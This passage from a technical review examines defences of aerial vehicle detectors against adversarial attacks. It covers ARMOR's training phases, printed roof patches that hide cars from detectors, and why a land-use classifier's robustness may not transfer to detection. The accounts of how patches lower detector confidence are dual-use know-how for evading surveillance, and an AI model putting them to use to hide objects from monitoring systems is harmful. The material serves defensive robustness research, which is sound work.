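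| With phase 3, no phase 2 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Blackened backgrounds contribute most. Without phase 3, however, the detector learns to treat anything that isn't black as a car, so it draws boxes around much of the background in normal images, and its AP on clean images drops to 0.64. Training on the original images in phase 3 corrects this.

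It is less clear why removing the background should help against a patch on the car. Wang and colleagues argue that ARMOR's features are limited to what matters about cars, and support this with geometric measurements. ARMOR's features vary along slightly fewer directions than the starting model's, 1.64 compared with 1.74 on average. That gap is small compared with the spread between images, which is over 0.5. The starting model had also never trained on the street, so the gap could come from ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating the measurements on the detector in the table's second row would show whether it does.

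### Confidence on a car and AP over a scene

ARMOR's reported gain in confidence of up to 0.32 comes from tests with defence-aware patches, where it averages 0.62 and the best competing defence averages 0.30. The competitors include one that searches for patches and masks them, one that applies JPEG compression, and one that averages predictions over noisy copies of the image. The real gap could be larger, because the competitors faced an easier test. Their "defence-aware" patch was generated from the underlying fine-tuned detector without accounting for the added defence.

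The gap almost disappears in AP. ARMOR has an AP of 0.97 under defence-aware patches, and the detector with only fine-tuning and weather effects has 0.95. The gap can disappear because AP depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. If every patched car has a confidence of 0.14 and every false box has 0.05, AP is perfect, yet a system that discards boxes below the usual threshold of 0.5 finds no cars. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would recover the cars without retraining.

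On this one street, adjusting the confidence threshold might provide some of ARMOR's benefit without ARMOR. But the right threshold depends on an attack that the operator has not seen yet, and low confidence is an unreliable guide to AP. The detectors in the first two rows of the table have similar confidence under the defence-aware patch, 0.11 and 0.14, but their APs are 0.27 and 0.95. The detector without phase 3 has a higher average confidence, 0.59, but an AP of only 0.30, because it is also confident about things that are not cars.

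Neither score shows how well the detector would work in a crowded overhead scene, because the test images show the same street as the training images, from the same camera, with only one class to detect. A DOTA tile may hold hundreds of vehicles among containers, skips and rooftop equipment, where a car detected with a confidence of 0.14 would be ranked among many false boxes. ARMOR's higher confidence could help more there than on the street, but it might also produce more false boxes. Determining its overall effect would require measuring AP on such tiles.

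### Stronger patches and other scenes

Wang and colleagues also varied the defence-aware attack, one choice at a time. ARMOR's average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 and was lowest when the patch started from a random pattern instead of the transferred one. By AutoAttack's rule of counting the worst result, 0.48 is a better summary than 0.62, and it is just below the usual threshold. Wang and colleagues report no attack that combines the changes. They did not test the competing defences against these variants, so 0.48 can't be compared directly with those defences' 0.30.

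On the second dataset, which a moving drone recorded over a crowded car park, ARMOR did better still. The table gives average confidence.

| Detector | Clean | Random patch | Transferred | Defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The random patch barely affects the fine-tuned detector, so most of the damage must come from the adversarial pattern rather than from covering part of the roof. The patch studies by Czaja's and Mei's groups lacked this control. ARMOR also helped a much smaller detector, YOLOv11n. A patch computed on YOLOv3 lowered its confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 with ordinary fine-tuning, but confidence stayed at 0.68 with ARMOR.

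### Printed patches on cars

ARMOR uses the street images and the assumptions about the attacker from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The group was one of the first to print such patches and photograph them from above. The attacker wants to hide a particular car and knows the detector, but can only put printed material on the car's roof or on the ground around it. A single pattern has to work in every image. The group photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone at 60 m. In their examples, roof patches lowered the detector's confidence for two cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, and strips around a third car lowered it from 0.914 to 0.288.

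Simulation is a poor guide to which patch placement works best outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, strips around the car worked best when pasted into image files, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average. With printed patches, the roof worked better, leaving only 20% to 34% of the original confidence. The paper attributes this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Simulating weather while designing the patches did not necessarily improve them, although weather effects clearly helped ARMOR's detector.

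Wang and colleagues printed the transferred patch and put it on a real car in the same street. Average confidence was 0.01 for the starting model, 0.38 after fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR, close to the results for pasted patches. They did not print a patch designed against ARMOR, so the physical test covers only an attacker who does not know about the defence.

In a further test with three palm-sized toy cars, ARMOR did better than the fine-tuned detector on patched cars but worse on unpatched ones. The toys moved fast enough to blur, unlike the cars used in training. With the printed patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59, compared with 0.23 for the fine-tuned detector. Without a patch, ARMOR's was 0.65 and the fine-tuned detector's was 0.95. The suspected reason is that ARMOR depends more on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes. Nearly every car in ordinary traffic is unpatched,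 so an operator would probably notice this loss long before encountering an attack.

All these cameras were close to the ground. The roof patches measured about 1.2 × 0.8 m, so at a ground resolution of 0.3 m they would cover about four by three pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern. The results therefore apply much more to cameras on drones and tall buildings than to satellites.

### Looking for a robust starting model

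Earlier work on robust fine-tuning with little data assumes a pre-trained model that is already robust. Wang and colleagues object that such a model may not exist, especially for detection. Their objection is fair for a whole detector but too pessimistic for the backbone alone, since robust ImageNet classifiers are public and have worked in detectors for everyday photographs. A defender committed to YOLOv3 would still need an adversarially trained version of its backbone, Darknet-53. The public classifiers also learned to resist faint noise, and in the PBCAT comparison this robustness carried over unevenly to patches.

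A land-use classifier could be another source. Scenes take less work to label than objects, since each image needs one label instead of dozens of boxes. NWPU-RESISC45 is about 40 times the size of the street training set. But it is also about 40 times smaller than ImageNet, which would be a disadvantage in adversarial training. *Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* notes that land-use classifiers already overfit for lack of labelled scenes, so a detector built on a classifier trained with a small scene dataset would also suffer from the shortage. MEET, with its million labelled scenes, would be a more promising start.

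The difference between scene classification and detection is a bigger obstacle to transfer than the number of images. ARMOR's largest gain came from blacking out everything except the cars, but a land-use classifier relies heavily on that background. It recognizes "parking" by tarmac, bays and access roads as well as by vehicles. If ARMOR's explanation is right, adversarial training on scenes could make background features robust instead of the object features a detector needs. This should be less of a problem for scene classes that centre on one kind of object, such as airplane, ship or storage tank. The street experiment would be a good test of adversarial pretraining on scenes, because a detector trained on 780 images depends heavily on what it learned beforehand.

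Pre-training can also work without scene labels. In *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) move adversarial training into a pre-training stage designed for overhead detection. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of images, so it can train on unlabelled footage. They aim to raise robustness without the usual loss of clean accuracy. If the resulting features hold up under small-step PGD, this approach may suit an operator with a lot of footage and few labels better than a land-use classifier would.

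### Two attackers and no measurement of transfer

Robustness to faint noise gives no assurance against patches, or the reverse, so ARMOR and the detector trained by Ci's group are not interchangeable. The ARMOR experiments include no faint whole-image attacks, and Ci and colleagues mention no patches in their abstract. An operator worried about both kinds of attack would have to test each defence against the kind the other was designed for.

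Neither study is designed to measure transfer from scene classification. Ci's group describes a comparison between ways of training the detector. In ARMOR, every version of YOLOv3 starts from the same weights, which were trained for detection, without robust training, on everyday photographs and then on overhead images of cars.

ARMOR gives some evidence that a fine-tuned detector inherits weaknesses from its starting model. A patch computed on the starting model still lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36, even though fine-tuning had adapted the detector to the street. Whether a detector would also inherit robustness from a robust scene classifier remains untested.

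## Why one correct scene label does not secure many small detections

There are reasons to expect that little of a land-use classifier's robustness would transfer to an overhead detector, but they vary in strength. Some follow from arithmetic, some rest on measurements with everyday photographs, and some are conjecture.

### A car park with half its cars hidden

In this example, a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel tile shows a car park with 60 cars, each in a box of about 16 × 16 pixels. At 0.3 m per pixel, the tile is about 300 m wide. The numbers of cars, misses and false alarms are illustrative, but the detector's design determines the number of decisions.

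FCOS, a one-pass detector, makes a prediction at every location on five feature maps. According to *LipSSD*, neighbouring locations on these maps are 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels apart, a distance called the stride. The tile therefore has

$$128^2+64^2+32^2+16^2+8^2=21{,}824$$

locations. That is a normal number, since *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 candidates per image for detectors of this kind. During training, FCOS counts a location as part of an object if it lies inside a true box, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains. If the finest map handles the cars, each box contains about four locations. The 60 cars then account for 240 locations, or 1.1% of the total, and nearly everything else is background.

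Suppose that an attack hides 30 of the cars, and that the detector also reports an object at 0.1% of all locations by mistake. If each false alarm produces its own box, there are about 22 false boxes, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{30}{30+22}\approx 0.58,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{30}{60}=0.50.$$

The 30 hidden cars cover only 0.7% of the tile's pixels, and a scene classifier can still label the tile "parking", which counts as a full success in robust accuracy. The detector's AP, however, is 0.50 if all the correct boxes rank above the false ones and 0.29 if they all rank below.

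The detector misses half the cars but is still correct at 99.3% of locations, a figure that would be remarkable as a scene classifier's robust accuracy. Its errors are at the 120 locations inside the hidden cars and at 22 background locations.

### Thousands of decisions under one perturbation

If an attack hides each car with probability $q$, the expected recall is $1-q$ whether the tile holds six cars or 60, but the chance of losing at least one car grows with the number of cars. With $q=1\%$ and independent misses, that chance is $1-0.99^{60}$, or 45%, for a tile of 60 cars. This hardly affects a count, but it is a serious problem for a user who must find every car.

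More objects also don't force the attacker to spread a faint perturbation more thinly. The budget limits each pixel separately, so using all of it on one car leaves all of it available for the next. If the loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ for car $j$ depended only on its own group of pixels, with perturbation $\delta_j$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_j \mathcal{L}_j(\delta_j)=\sum_j\max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_j(\delta_j).$$

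If each car depended on a separate group of pixels, every car would face the worst perturbation that the budget allows. In a real detector, these groups overlap. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the receptive field of a ResNet-50 feature, meaning the area of the image that can influence it, as 483 × 483 pixels. Neighbouring cars therefore share most of the pixels that affect them, so one perturbation has to work against several cars at once and may not be the worst possible for each. This helps the detector somewhat, but how much is unknown for overhead images.

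In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) make a general argument about adversarial patches. A robust classifier protects only one label per image, but a detector's labels and boxes must all be correct. They add that a classifier's mistakes on clean images do much more harm when a detector relies on it at many places in the image. The provably robust classifiers of the time already made many such mistakes, and even the best of them lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by more than 20%.

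### What averaging protects

A ResNet classifier ends with a grid of $N$ feature cells. It averages them over the whole image and computes the class scores from that average. Let $\Delta_i$ be the shift that an attack causes in cell $i$. If the attack reaches only a set $K$ of $k$ cells, the mean feature $\bar u$ moves by

$$\|\bar u'-\bar u\|=\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i\in K}\Delta_i\Big\|\le\frac{k}{N}\,\max_{i\in K}\|\Delta_i\|.$$

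A patch that reaches 1% of the cells can thus move the mean by at most 1% of the largest shift in any cell. A whole-image perturbation reaches every cell, so $k=N$ and the factor is one. If it moves every cell by the same vector $v$, the mean also moves by $v$. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of patches but not of whole-image perturbations, which fits the near-total failure of ordinary AID classifiers under AutoAttack.

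A detection head scores each location using the features near it, rather than an average over the whole image. A shift in the features around one car therefore affects that car's score at full strength under either kind of attack.

How much averaging dilutes a patch depends on the receptive field. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, a receptive field $r$ pixels wide and a stride of $s$, Xiang and Mittal give the largest number of affected cells along each side as

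$$\Big\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\Big\rceil.$$

A patch as large as one car ($p=16$) can affect 16 cells per side in a ResNet-50 ($r=483$, $s=32$), or 256 of the 1,024 cells in the example. In a network with $r=17$ and $s=8$, it can affect four per side, or 16 of 16,384. The guaranteed dilution is therefore only a factor of four in the first network, but about 1,000 in the second. The actual dilution in the ResNet-50 is usually greater than guaranteed, because each feature responds far more to the centre of its receptive field than to the edges.

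However, the derivation does not limit how large the shift in a single cell can be. Xiang and colleagues measured how a patch covering 3% of the pixels affects a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Cells with a wrong prediction, clean | Cells with a wrong prediction, attacked | Images misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
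| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, over 40% of the cells still pointed to the right class, but nearly every image received the wrong label because the patch produced extreme values in some cells, which dominated the average. Xiang and colleagues therefore consider plain averaging insecure and replace it with a procedure that finds and masks abnormal cells.

In the car-park tile, a patch covering 3% of the pixels would be 177 pixels wide and cover the area of 123 cars. A single painted roof is a much weaker attack on the scene label. Czaja's group found large sites harder to attack with patches of a fixed size, as expected from the dilution argument, but they did not measure the shifts in individual cells.

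### Scores for empty ground

Land-use classes have no equivalent of a detector's background, and the loss function shows what this leaves out of adversarial training. A classifier turns its raw scores $z_j$ into probabilities by

$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every class score doesn't change a scene classifier's softmax probabilities, so cross-entropy training, with or without attacks, controls only the differences between scores. But many one-pass detectors compute a separate confidence for each class from its score $z_c$, as $1/(1+e^{-z_c})$. They discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, so the actual values of the scores matter too.

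Suppose a model scores an object 2 for "car" and −1 for "van". A classifier choosing between the two gives "car" a probability of 95%. If an attack lowers both scores by 4, that probability stays the same. But in a detector that computes its confidence in each class separately, confidence in "car" falls from 0.88 to 0.12, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector no longer reports the car.

The calculation is exact for the classifier's final scores, but a detector built on that classifier discards the layer that produces them and keeps only the backbone. Adversarial training on scenes may leave the same weakness in the backbone's features, though this is a conjecture. It is consistent with the errors Li, Chen and Hu found under attack on COCO, which were mainly missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

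Background also dominates the head's training data. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* addresses this by giving little weight to locations that the detector already handles well, so that thousands of easy patches of tarmac don't outweigh a few cars. This corrects the imbalance in training but does not make the decision at each location resistant to attack.

DetectorGuard is designed to get that resistance from a provably robust classifier, which it applies across the image to estimate where objects are present. It takes the boxes from an ordinary detector. If the classifier finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert. If the detector has a box that the classifier missed, the system accepts the box, so the classifier's misses do no harm on clean images. Clean performance fell by less than 1% on PASCAL VOC, COCO and the driving dataset KITTI.

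DetectorGuard's guarantee covers one patch of limited size and only objects for which the proof succeeds. It ensures either a detection or an alert, so an attacker may still be able to cause many alerts. But DetectorGuard shows that a classifier's robustness can help a detector when the classifier's task is changed to deciding whether an object is present. A land-use classifier that labels whole tiles would need retraining for that task.

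### Attacks on classes and attacks on boxes

Box placement is another plausible weak point, because a scene classifier never learns to place a box. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* reports separate attacks on the classification loss and the box loss, which allows a test of this. The table covers three adversarially trained detectors with robust ResNet-50 backbones on COCO, at an attack budget of 4/255. DN-DETR is a transformer-based detector. AP75 counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.75.

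| Detector | AP50: clean | Class attack | Box attack | AP75: clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 31.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 28.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 33.4 | 17.1 | 25.0 |

At AP50, the attack on classification damages all three detectors far more than the attack on box placement. This result and the error breakdown indicate that the detectors are more vulnerable when distinguishing objects from background than when placing boxes. The two attacks do not fully isolate these tasks, because both pass through the same backbone and an attack on one loss can also damage the other output.

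At AP75, the gap nearly closes for Faster R-CNN, though not for FCOS. This matters for overhead images because small boxes tolerate much smaller errors. If a predicted box has the same size as a true box of width $w$ but lies $d$ pixels too far along both axes, their overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{(w-d)^2}{2w^2-(w-d)^2}.$$

In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) show that when $d$ grows from one pixel to four, the overlap falls from 0.90 to 0.65 for a 36-pixel box, and from 0.53 to 0.06 for a 6-pixel box. Solving the formula for an overlap of 0.5 gives a maximum permissible error of about $0.18\,w$. The average object sizes given below for each dataset come from the same paper.

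| Object | Width | Largest error for AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| average COCO object | 99.5 pixels | 18.3 pixels |
| average DOTA object | 55.3 pixels | 10.1 pixels |
| car in the example | 16 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| average object in AI-TOD, an aerial dataset | 12.8 pixels | 2.3 pixels |

Detectors usually predict boxes relative to the scale of the object or feature map, so if an attack shifts a box, the shift probably shrinks with the object. If the shift were instead a fixed number of pixels, the COCO results at AP75 would be the better guide to small cars, because AP50 allows the same error in pixels for a 16-pixel car as AP75 does for a 40-pixel object. Box placement would then look nearly as weak as classification in Faster R-CNN.

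On COCO's small objects, Faster R-CNN's AP was 9.7 under the box attack and 5.6 under the class attack. The class attack also lowered small-object AP more for the other two detectors, so classification remains the weaker point for small objects as well. No comparable figures seem to exist for overhead images, where many objects are smaller still.

### Sixteen pixels of car

Several studies find that detectors under attack do worse on small objects. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) reports that mAP fell 10% to 20% more for small objects than for larger ones in older detectors such as Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and FCOS. The gap was smaller in newer detectors but still significant. Zhang and Wang also list images with small objects among the cases their adversarially trained detectors handled poorly.

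It is tempting to explain this by the number of pixels, as if an attacker could overwhelm 256 pixels more easily than 25,600. A simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose a detector adds up the $n$ pixel values inside a car's outline, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the car's contrast with the ground adds $c$ per pixel. The car raises the sum by $cn$, and the attacker can lower it by at most $\epsilon n$. Independent pixel noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ varies the sum by about $\sigma\sqrt n$. If the detector requires a sum of $z\sigma\sqrt n$ to keep false alarms rare, an average car passes when

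$$c>\epsilon+\frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

With an attack budget of 8 brightness steps, noise of 40 steps and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% ($z\approx3.1$), a 16-pixel car needs a contrast of 15.7 steps, compared with 7.7 without an attack. A 160-pixel object needs 8.8 instead of 0.8. The attack adds eight steps in both cases, so having few pixels makes the car harder to find but doesn't give the attacker more power over each pixel. Small cars are already closer to the detection limit, so the same eight steps hide more of them. This agrees with Li, Chen and Hu's conclusion that robustness by object size follows clean accuracy.

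The model leaves out the surroundings. A feature with a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels covers about 910 pixels of surroundings for every pixel of a 16-pixel car, but only about eight per pixel of a 160-pixel object. If the detector gives those surrounding pixels even a small weight, the attacker can use them too, and their combined effect grows with their number. For small objects, this effect could exceed anything the attacker can achieve by changing the object itself. This is a conjecture about trained detectors, whose features also favour the centre of the receptive field, which would weaken the effect. ARMOR's gain from blackened backgrounds is consistent with the conjecture, although ARMOR defends against patches.

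*Category-wise Attack* (2020) attacks CenterNet, a detector that marks objects as key points on a map. It suggests another reason why large objects survive more often, which is that they have more key points and the attack has to suppress all of them. FCOS has similar redundancy. A 16-pixel car contains about four locations on the finest map, whereas a 160-pixel building contains 25 on the map with a stride of 32. But predictions inside one object use overlapping pixels, so a single perturbation may suppress many of them together.

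A scene classifier does not need most of this detail. If a user shrinks the tile to 256 × 256 pixels before classification, each car is four pixels wide, but the rows of bays may still be enough for the label "parking".

### Coarse features after adversarial training

Another hypothesis is that adversarial training itself makes small objects harder to detect. It may lead a network to rely on coarse patterns instead of fine detail. The network can still label a scene correctly without that detail, but it may miss small objects.

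The first half has good support on photographs. Researchers usually test it by splitting images into low spatial frequencies, where brightness changes slowly across the image, and high ones, which carry fine texture and sharp edges. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) filtered images from Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on low frequencies alone and worse on high frequencies alone. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that on ImageNet such a network does not respond to fine texture such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing.

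High frequencies seem to contribute little to what robust networks can do. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), robust networks lost almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR images, and slightly more on Tiny ImageNet, when much of the high-frequency content was removed. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), a robust network reached 76.67% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 77.14% that an earlier study reported for an ordinary network using only low frequencies. These figures come from different experiments, so the match may be partly coincidental. But the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that adversarial training lowers accuracy on images that depend on high frequencies, so some useful information is still lost.

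*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) suggests as a reason that natural images have most of their content in the low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore the high ones without losing much. This may not hold equally for every kind of image. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues trained networks to use particular frequency ranges, and the same constraint gave robust accuracies that differed by up to 0.41 between datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that adversarial examples are neither purely high-frequency nor purely low-frequency.

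Coarse features do not guarantee robustness either. In *A Spectral Perspective*, training on low frequencies alone did not make a network robust. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that adversarial examples mislead robust networks mainly through their low and middle frequencies, and ordinary networks mainly through their middle and high ones. Smooth patterns such as FogFool's could therefore seriously test an adversarially trained land-use classifier.

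The closest measurements for the second half of the hypothesis are again Li, Chen and Hu's on COCO. The table compares AP on clean images after ordinary training and after adversarial training with a robust backbone.

| Detector | Small objects: ordinary | Adversarial | Share kept | Large objects: ordinary | Adversarial | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24.3 | 15.0 | 62% | 52.6 | 40.7 | 77% |
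| FCOS | 26.4 | 16.4 | 62% | 54.4 | 40.8 | 75% |
| DN-DETR | 19.4 | 12.5 | 64% | 62.0 | 49.6 | 80% |

In all three detectors, adversarial training reduced AP on clean images by a larger share for small objects than for larger ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't prove the cause, because anything that weakens a detector might affect the hardest objects first. Results with a different backbone support that alternative. When Li, Chen and Hu replaced the robust ResNet-50 in Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, a more accurate robust network, clean AP rose by 29% for small objects and 15% for large ones. The pattern was weaker in FCOS and reversed in DN-DETR.

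It is also unclear whether a 16-pixel car counts as fine detail. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a pattern that repeats every four pixels is among their finer details. A network that ignored such patterns could still respond to the outline of a 16-pixel car. It would be more likely to miss the windscreen and the gap between neighbouring cars, which is two or three pixels wide if the cars are 0.6 to 0.9 m apart. A detector that missed the gap might draw one box around two cars, but this error would not affect the scene label "parking".

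### Texture in land-use images

None of the frequency experiments above used overhead images. The nearest evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much classifiers depend on shape, texture and colour by suppressing one at a time. To suppress texture, the study used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. Its overhead datasets included UC Merced and AID.

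Suppressing texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five overhead datasets, and the average drop was larger than on everyday photographs or medical images. Disrupting shape reduced accuracy less on overhead images than on everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues suggest that many land-use classes, such as fields and residential areas, consist of texture-like patterns.

All these classifiers were trained from scratch in the ordinary way, so the experiment doesn't show what adversarial training would do to them. If adversarial training reduced their use of texture, as it does for photograph classifiers, they would lose more useful information than photograph classifiers do. That could contribute to the drop in clean accuracy that Li, Xie and colleagues measured on UC Merced. It could also affect a detector. In an image of a car park, the rows of cars are part of the texture, so a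 backbone that learned to ignore texture might also respond less to the cars.

Two small experiments could test some of this conjecture. One is to apply Burgert and colleagues' filters to the same land-use classifier before and after adversarial training. The other is to run an ordinary and an adversarially trained detector on clean DIOR tiles at normal size and enlarged to twice the width. Enlargement makes fine detail coarser without adding information. If the adversarially trained detector gained clearly more AP on small vehicles from enlargement than the ordinary one, a loss of sensitivity to fine detail would be a likely cause.
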